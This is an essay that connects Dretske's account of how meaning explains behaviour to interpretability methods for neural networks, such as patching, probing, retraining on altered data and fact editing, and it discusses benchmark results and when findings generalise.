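Dretske answered this objection at a conference in 1991 by suggesting that meaning works as a pointer. On this view, saying that C means "the light is on" directs attention to the earlier indication that built the link. Ludwig replies that meaning would then not be causally relevant to behaviour, although Dretske set out to show that it is. We could also skip the pointer and cite the indication directly.

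Ludwig also presents the objection as a dilemma. In Dretske's theory, "C means that the light is on" is roughly short for "C causes some movement because it indicated the light". If we put the longer phrase into Dretske's explanation, we get:

C causes pressing because (C causes some movement because it indicated the light).

Whatever explains why C causes pressing also explains why C causes some movement. So the whole statement in brackets would have to explain its own first half, which the indication already explains. Dretske could avoid this by saying that C means whatever it once indicated. But then almost everything would have a meaning, since almost everything has indicated something.

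The dilemma seems weaker than the point about timing. People often give explanations like "The road is shut because the council shut it for repairs." This repeats that the road is shut, but it is informative because it mentions the repairs. A statement about meaning could be informative in the same way, which is roughly Dretske's idea of a pointer. But the repairs are what led to the closure, and in the rat's case the earlier indication is what led to the link. Ludwig is therefore right that, by Dretske's own definition, meaning isn't the structuring cause.

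Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, reach the same conclusion and take it further. Their argument has three steps:

- If facts about meaning are structuring causes, Dretske has to distinguish meanings much more finely than seems reasonable. For example, suppose the rat later learns to pull a chain when the same light comes on. If the meaning has to explain each link, C may need one meaning for pressing and another for pulling, although we would naturally say that it means "the light is on" both times.
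- Even these finely divided meanings are poor candidates, because facts about information do the job better. This is close to Ludwig's point that the earlier indication built the link.
- Facts about information aren't the real structuring causes either. The real ones are facts of co-instantiation, which means that certain things actually occurred together.

The third step makes sense given what could have changed the rat's brain. "C indicated the light" is partly a claim that C would not have occurred without the light. But the rat's reward system could respond only to the actual occasions when C occurred, the rat pressed the bar and food arrived.

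An example Stich uses for another purpose supports this. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and Stich assumes that viceroys, which look almost the same, are harmless. Where both are common, a bird that can't tell them apart has no state that indicates monarchs alone. Stich imagines a region where viceroys gradually become rarer from one end to the other, and points out that there is no principled place where the birds' state starts to indicate only monarchs. But the learning doesn't depend on settling this. A bird learns from the butterflies it eats, so one that has eaten only monarchs should learn the same response anywhere in the region.

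Dretske could reply that indication is an earlier cause. A single switch controlled both the light and the bar, so the light and the working bar kept occurring together. This wiring made C a reliable sign and also produced the occasions from which the rat learned. This seems a fair defence of indication as a cause, but it doesn't extend to meaning, which still arises only after the link has formed.

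Stich also objects that C indicated many things besides the light, including that the switch was closed, that the experimenter was in the lab and that pressing the bar would produce food. The light helped build the link by producing C, and the working bar helped by producing the reward, so we can't tell from the causal history which of them C stands for. We could therefore know all the structuring causes of a piece of behaviour and still not know the content of the state that produces it.

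### Whether the reply changes the subject

Many critics complained that Dretske had explained why beliefs of a certain type lead to movements of a certain type, but not how a belief's meaning contributes to a particular movement. The rat's training history explains why it pressed the bar at noon in the same way that it explains every other press.

Ludwig adds that we aren't normally asking about the past when we ask for someone's reasons. If we were convinced that someone came into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain what they did by what they believed and wanted. Defenders of Dretske can say that this begs the question by assuming that a person without a history has beliefs. Ludwig replies that how easily we imagine the case is some evidence against the theory. This will not persuade those who accept Dretske's verdict on Swampman. They can add that a description may refer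 to the past even when nobody is interested in the past. For example, calling a red patch sunburn says what caused it, whether or not we care when it happened.

A more serious problem is that one belief can lead to many kinds of behaviour. Someone who believes you have insulted them may insult you back, plan revenge or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. Likewise, if the bar starts to give electric shocks whenever the light is on, the rat may learn to run away from the bar when it sees the light. C then causes running, and the original training can't explain that link, even though we would still want to mention that the rat noticed the light when we explain why it runs.

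Dretske could say that learning recruits C for a wider role, in which its effects depend on the animal's other states. Ludwig doubts that reward could produce such a role, because reward responds to what reaches the animal, such as food in its mouth, and not to the distant fact that C indicates. Neural networks partly answer this doubt, because training adjusts many weights together over varied inputs, so a state can acquire effects that depend on other states, as the signal for the repeated name does in GPT-2 small. But Ludwig's point about reward also applies to training, which responds only to the inputs and target outputs it receives, not to what they are about.

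Ludwig also denies that distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes ends the competition between explanations by reasons and biological explanations. A biologist can explain why M happened, and can also explain why C causes M by describing how reward changed the connections in the rat's brain. A complete record of weight updates would provide the same kind of explanation for a network. Dretske later acknowledged that he had conflated two problems: how explanations by reasons can coexist with biological ones, and how a meaning that isn't intrinsic to the brain can explain anything. He said his account was mainly meant for the second. That is a reasonable response to the charge of changing the subject, but it leaves the first problem unsolved.

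Ludwig suggests that the two kinds of explanation need not compete. We can explain why a computer doesn't sink through a desk by the desk's solidity or by electrostatic forces at the two surfaces. Both explanations are good because the desk's small-scale structure accounts for its solidity. Reasons might depend on the brain in a similar way, although Ludwig leaves open exactly what the dependence would have to be.

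### Content as an explanation of success and failure

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, agrees with Dretske that content's explanatory power comes partly from how a system came to be arranged as it is. But unlike Dretske, he uses content mainly to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. When the rat presses the bar because the light is on, it gets food. If a reflection produces C while the light is off, the rat presses the bar and gets nothing, which we can explain by saying that C misrepresented the light.

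An obvious objection is that we can describe the whole process without mentioning content: light enters the eye, C occurs and muscles contract. Shea replies that this description misses a pattern. The rat may see the light from any corner of the cage, with a different image on its retina each time, and it may press the bar with either paw. All these cases begin with a light and end with a pressed bar, with C in between. Shea calls this bridging, because content connects C to distant conditions across many different inputs and movements.

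Shea contrasts such cases with a rifle, in which pulling the trigger moves the firing pin, which sets off the cartridge. We could say that the pin's movement represents that someone has pulled the trigger, but this would only rename each step of the mechanical explanation. The contrast also helps with an objection Shea takes from William Ramsey, that Dretske's theory is too generous because a part's reliability as an indicator can explain its place in a mechanism even when the part doesn't represent anything. Shea therefore also requires that the system produce its results robustly, in varied circumstances, and that its internal processing carry out a procedure for achieving them.

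Shea allows that content could explain behaviour without itself being the cause, just as squareness explains why a square peg won't fit into a round hole of the same area. One could say that the real cause is the particular bits of wood that collide. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call an explanation that cites the squareness a program explanation. It picks out what all such failures have in common without naming the specific cause in each case. Shea also warns against concluding that only the lower-level causes are real, since the same reasoning would imply that neurons have no causal power and only molecules do.

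This account limits what the identical-weights argument shows, but doesn't overturn it. The untrained network has the same bridging patterns as the trained one, so bridging alone can't distinguish them. But the untrained network has no past that explains why the patterns exist and sets a standard for success. Content can therefore help explain why the trained network behaves as it does, even though removing its history but keeping its weights would leave every output unchanged.

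### What experiments on networks can test

Let f(x; w) be a network's output for input x and weights w. An ablation or a patch sets some activation h to a new value h′ and measures

f(x; w, h ← h′).

The training data don't appear in this formula, so two networks with the same weights will always give the same result. Patching can show that C causes M and what would happen if C were different, but not why C came to cause M.

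Retraining a network on altered data varies its learning history. If training on data D produces weights T(D), then retraining on D′ produces weights T(D′), and we can compare the outputs f(x; T(D)) and f(x; T(D′)). This tests whether some feature of the data helped build the disposition, which is a question about structuring causes. It doesn't isolate content, because the outputs can differ only if the new data change the weights, and that physical difference is enough to explain any difference in output.

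In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that closely resembles the rat's training. They studied Olmo-3-7B, a language model trained only to predict text, and found that it solved many more mathematics problems when they began its answer with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". That word opened 83% of the artificially generated examples of step-by-step reasoning in the data from a late stage of the model's training.

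To test whether these examples mattered, they repeated this stage with "chicken" in place of "okay" throughout the data. They kept the starting weights, data order and random seed the same. When an answer opened with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data solved 2.4% of the problems, while the model trained on the edited data solved 37.2%. In one case, the model trained on the original data made up a problem about chicken nuggets instead. The model trained on the edited data still used "chicken" for the bird or the food in other contexts.

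Wang and colleagues compare this to Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a signal that had nothing to do with food. They don't discuss Dretske, but his distinction seems to fit. The word "Chicken" triggers the reasoning, and the edited documents are a structuring cause because they explain why the word leads to reasoning instead of a story about nuggets. The edit was the only planned difference between the two runs, which is strong evidence that it created the new disposition.

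A disposition can outlast the removal of data that could have built it, as the old cue shows. After the edit, the probability that the model would begin an answer with "Okay" by itself after the opening line breaks fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. But when the researchers supplied the word, the model still solved 38.3% of the problems. "Okay" had already improved its accuracy before this stage of training, so earlier data had probably built the link. To break the link, the researchers had to give the word a new use. They replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents, and accuracy with the old cue fell to 0.2% because the model now wrote a question instead of solving the one it had.

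These comparisons concern the link between a word and the text that follows. Dretske's claim is about an internal state, so testing it would also require finding the state that "Chicken" produces and showing, by patching, that it leads to the reasoning.

Even then, retraining could not settle Dretske's dispute with Hofmann and Schulte. Suppose two laboratories train identical networks on identical data in the same order. In one laboratory's surroundings, a feature and a label go together because of a law of nature, and in the other's they go together by chance. A state that tracks the feature may indicate what the label stands for in the first laboratory, but not in the second. Since training uses only the examples, both networks end up with the same weights. An experimenter can change which features and labels occur together in the data, but retraining on the same pairings can't show whether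 it also matters that the state indicated what the label stands for.

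## Which method answers which question, and do they agree?

The methods change different things, so two of them can give different results about the same component without either being wrong. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The table compares the methods. A "run" is one pass of an input through the network.

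| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | Strongest conclusion | Typical error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Only the inputs | The network and its activations | The activations carry information about the property | The network doesn't use the information | One run per example, plus a small classifier |
| Ablation | Whether a component contributes | Weights and input | On these inputs, the behaviour depends on what the component carried | Backups hide the loss, or general disruption exaggerates it | One run per component and input |
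| Activation patching | A component's value, taken from another input | Weights and base input | What differs between the two inputs at this component affects the answer | The chosen pair hides a component, or several components are each sufficient | One run per component and pair, fewer with gradients |
| Writing a state in | The reading along a chosen direction | Weights and input | The state can control the behaviour | The edit acts through an unusual pathway | One run per edit and strength |
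| Alignment search | The values in a learned subspace | Weights, base input and the rest of the activation | On these inputs, the subspace responds as the causal model predicts | The search creates the effect it reports | A training process for each variable and location |
| Retraining on altered data | The training examples | Architecture and training procedure | The altered examples affected what the model learned | Other examples make up for the missing ones | A training run per dataset and seed |
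| Training-time intervention | How one component develops | The training data | The component affects how the network learns the behaviour | The intervention disrupts other learning | A training run per condition and seed |

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using three levels of causal question that Judea Pearl distinguished. For subject–verb agreement, the levels might look like this:

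- Association: activations at this layer predict whether the subject is singular or plural.
- Intervention: copying in an activation from a plural sentence makes "are" more likely, on average over the test sentences.
- Counterfactual: in this particular sentence, where the model wrongly wrote "are", it would have written "is" if the activation had been different.

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. An average effect of 2 points, for example, might be 5 points in half the sentences and −1 in the other half, so we can't infer from it what would have happened in any one sentence.

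Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching can't establish counterfactual claims, because it lacks a model of the hidden factors we have to hold fixed when we imagine a past event going differently. This seems too strict for claims about activations. A network with fixed weights and no random sampling computes everything from its input, so there are no hidden factors to infer. A researcher can run the same sentence again with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient again to find out whether they would have recovered without a drug. Joshi and colleagues also list when patching gives the counterfactual answer as an open question. Their objection is stronger for claims about what activations represent, because a condition such as "if the model had represented the subject as singular" could describe many different edits, and these may lead to different answers.

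Joshi and colleagues also examined how often researchers' wording goes beyond their evidence. Language models, with some human checking, rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method reached. Papers on circuits had the highest average rate, 64%. But the scheme treats words such as "encodes" and phrases such as "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, and many researchers use them more loosely. Reclassifying claims that depended only on such conventions lowers the overall rate to 47%. The models' ratings of each claim's level also agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues warn that the result concerns wording and doesn't show that the findings are unreliable.

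### One case across several methods

Researchers have studied subject–verb agreement with most of the methods in the table. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, used pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which call for "is" and "are". They used several methods to find a direction for grammatical number, patched it from one sentence (the source) into the other (the base), and measured the change in the log odds of the source's verb against the base's. They took the largest effect across parts of the sentence at each layer, then averaged these effects over layers. The table gives results for Pythia-1B.

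| Between subject and verb | Whole state | DAS | Probe | Difference of means | Direction of greatest variation | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "near the senators" | 4.91 | 5.81 | 4.78 | 3.86 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| "that liked the senators" | 5.51 | 6.62 | 5.23 | 4.24 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| "that the senators liked" | 4.44 | 5.30 | 4.75 | 3.72 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Average of all 29 tasks | 4.23 | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 2.07 | 0.03 |

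A score of 4.78 means that the patch multiplied the odds of the source sentence's verb by about 120. The probe was trained only to tell singular sentences from plural ones, yet patching along its direction had 95% to 107% of the effect of patching the whole state. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information about grammatical number that a probe can read here. Patching along the direction of greatest variation had only a small effect, which shows that number isn't the main way these activations differ.

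DAS exceeds whole-state patching by about 20% on agreement tasks, but by a factor of 2.5 on the average task. So the methods' results are unusually close on agreement tasks, and we shouldn't expect them to be as close on others. The ranking of the methods also depends on how they are scored. When Arora and colleagues subtracted the effect on a control task with arbitrary labels, the probe scored 6.26 on the first kind of sentence and DAS only 4.74. The probe's score rose because the control effect can be negative. The coding error that Tanyel and Ayvaz found in 19 of the tasks may affect some of these figures.

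Other interventions support the same conclusion. Lasri and colleagues (2022) removed number information from BERT and found that the model relies on a linear encoding of number for agreement. Hao and Linzen (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 small, restoring components and corrupting them ranked the components almost identically for this task.

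Retraining can show how training data affects a model's behaviour, which these interventions miss. Wei and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on data in which they controlled how often verb forms appeared. The model often chose the correct form for subjects and verbs it had never seen together, so it had learned more than a list of pairs. But its choices also depended heavily on how common each verb form was.

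Patching can't detect such a bias if it is the same in both sentences. Suppose the model's preference for "is" over "are" is b + n after a singular subject and b − n after a plural one, where b is a bias towards the more common form. Patching grammatical number from one sentence to the other changes the preference by 2n, whatever b is. With b = 1 and n = 3, the preferences are 4 and −2, and the model gets both sentences right. With b = 4 and the same n, they are 7 and 1, so it writes "is" both times. The patch changes the preference by 6 in both cases. The two methods therefore don't conflict, because patching measured how the model uses number and retraining revealed another influence on the same choice.

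Results from filtered-corpus training agree with the first of Wei and colleagues' findings, because deleting direct evidence from the training corpus generally had only modest effects. Jumelet (2024) therefore concludes in *Finding Structure in Language Models* that language models can generalise from indirect evidence.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Methods can also seem to contradict each other about the same target. Causal tracing is activation patching with a prompt altered by noise. Researchers use it to find where a network recalls a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that where tracing locates a fact doesn't predict where editing it works best. The choice of layer predicted editing success far better than the tracing results did.

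A small example shows how both results can be right. Suppose a model has two layers that can change the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". When the Eiffel Tower is mentioned, layer 1 adds 3 to this difference and layer 2 adds nothing. With noise, the difference is 0. Restoring layer 1 brings it back to 3, while restoring layer 2 leaves it at 0, so tracing correctly locates the fact in layer 1. An editor then changes layer 2's weights so that it adds −5 whenever the Eiffel Tower is mentioned. The difference becomes −2 and the model answers "Rome", even though layer 2 had no part in the original answer.

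Tracing is used to find which activations supply the answer in the unmodified network, while editing tests where new weights could change that answer. A mismatch between their results therefore doesn't show that tracing is wrong. Tracing may still mislead, since noise can exaggerate how sharply a fact seems to be localised. But the mismatch does show that we can't infer where the model stored a fact from where an edit succeeds.

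Later results on ROME by Makelov and colleagues support this reading. So does later work by Tanyel and Ayvaz, who found many places where a learned patch changed the output but patching the whole state did not. They see the same separation in Hase and colleagues' result, but caution that their own figures come from patching and don't carry over to weight edits.

Location could still affect how well an edit generalises. In the example, layer 1 still signals "Paris", so any other component that reads this signal before layer 2 overrides it will use the old fact. Mueller and colleagues therefore suggest judging an edit by how well it performs on the intended task, how little of the network it changes, how widely it applies and whether it leaves other behaviour unchanged. Retraining every weight might work best on the tested prompts but still have unwanted side effects. Joshi and colleagues cite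 evidence that some edits stop working when someone rephrases the prompt.

### What benchmarks use as the right answer

Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they don't share an error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses appeared to find brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper points to similar artefacts in probing and even in causal analyses of networks. Benchmarks are meant to catch such errors by comparing each method's results with a known right answer, but for most networks the right answer is unknown.

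*MIB* handles this in two ways when it tests methods for finding circuits. For ordinary models, the standard is the full model's own behaviour. If m is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that behaves exactly like the full model has f = 1. The benchmark measures how far f is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better.

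The second standard is a model that the benchmark's developers trained to solve the indirect-object task using a known circuit. A method's score on this model is the chance that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, and guessing scores about 0.5.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
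| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Integrated gradients take the gradient at several points between the two activations, which helps when the response levels off. A learned mask tests many connections together and keeps as few as possible without changing the behaviour. Information flow routes compare what one component writes with what the next one reads, without any intervention.

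The two standards disagree about exact patching. It scores best on GPT-2 small, but on the known circuit it usually ranks a false connection above a true one. *MIB* offers two possible reasons: this slow method was run on fewer examples, and testing each connection alone may not predict the effect of removing several. Information flow routes show the reverse pattern. Reproducing a model's behaviour therefore doesn't show that a method has found the connections the model uses. However, the known circuit belongs to a single, specially trained network, which may differ from networks that learned the task from ordinary text.

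*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer scores from November 2025. One team averaged the scores of three attribution methods and reached a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 small. Another team dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples, and reached 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.01 on Qwen2.5 0.5B. These scores leave little room for improvement on this task. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the second team's method scored 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 of ordinary attribution patching.

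*MIB* also tests methods for finding variables, using a hypothesised causal model to define the right answer. For easy school science questions, the hypothesis is that the language model first finds the position of the right choice and then retrieves its letter. In Llama 3.1 8B, DAS had an interchange intervention accuracy of 74% for the position and 88% for the letter, averaged over layers. Selecting ordinary neurons gave 69% and 85%, and selecting features from sparse autoencoders gave 55% and 74%.

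On the carry-the-one variable in addition, DAS reached only 65% at its best layer, and the three other methods that select neurons or features did worse. Either the methods missed the variable or the model doesn't use it to add. An ablation by Sutter, Yao and colleagues in the same model favours the second explanation, at least for the subspace they found, because removing that subspace barely affected addition. If the model doesn't use the variable, a higher score on it would be more misleading.

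The same doubt applies to newer results. Arad and colleagues report significant gains in finding variables, but some of these gains come from nonlinear maps, which can match a causal model even in untrained networks. Tanyel and Ayvaz also note that a method may beat DAS by exaggerating the effect more, not by locating the variable better. Patching the whole state at the same place would help distinguish these two explanations.

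### When a result extends to other prompts

Researchers need to know that a result is stable on the original prompts before they ask whether it extends to new ones. Asiaee points out that researchers usually report a single score, even if they watched the results come in or added cases where they expected the explanation to fail. Such choices can change the score.

Counterfactual claims and predictions about unseen examples pose different problems. We can rerun an old sentence with a changed activation and still not know what the same change would do in a new sentence. The conference version of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* groups the two together and calls both often unverifiable in current studies.

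Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of when causal results carry over, which they call transportability. In the simplest case, the effect of an intervention depends only on the kind of prompt, c. The average effect on a new set of prompts is then

new average = Σ P_new(c) × effect(c),

where P_new(c) is the share of prompts of kind c in the new set. Suppose patching a head changes the choice of verb by 4 points when the verb directly follows its subject and by 1 point when another noun comes between them. If 90% of the original sentences are of the first kind, the average effect is 3.7. In a set where only 20% are, it is 1.6. The head has not changed, and a researcher who knew both effects could have predicted the new average.

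This calculation fails if the new set contains a kind of prompt that the original lacked, such as questions, where the verb comes before the subject. It also fails if the researcher has overlooked a difference that matters. Within one network, the weights stay the same, so a result can fail to carry over only because the prompts differ. A different network may solve the task differently, in which case reweighting the old results will not help.

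The results for Pythia-1B show that grammatical number has a similar effect in three kinds of sentence. Arora and colleagues learned a separate direction for each kind, so these results don't show that the model uses the same direction in all three. A direct test would be to learn the direction from sentences like "The author near the senators" and patch it, unchanged, in sentences like "The author that the senators liked".
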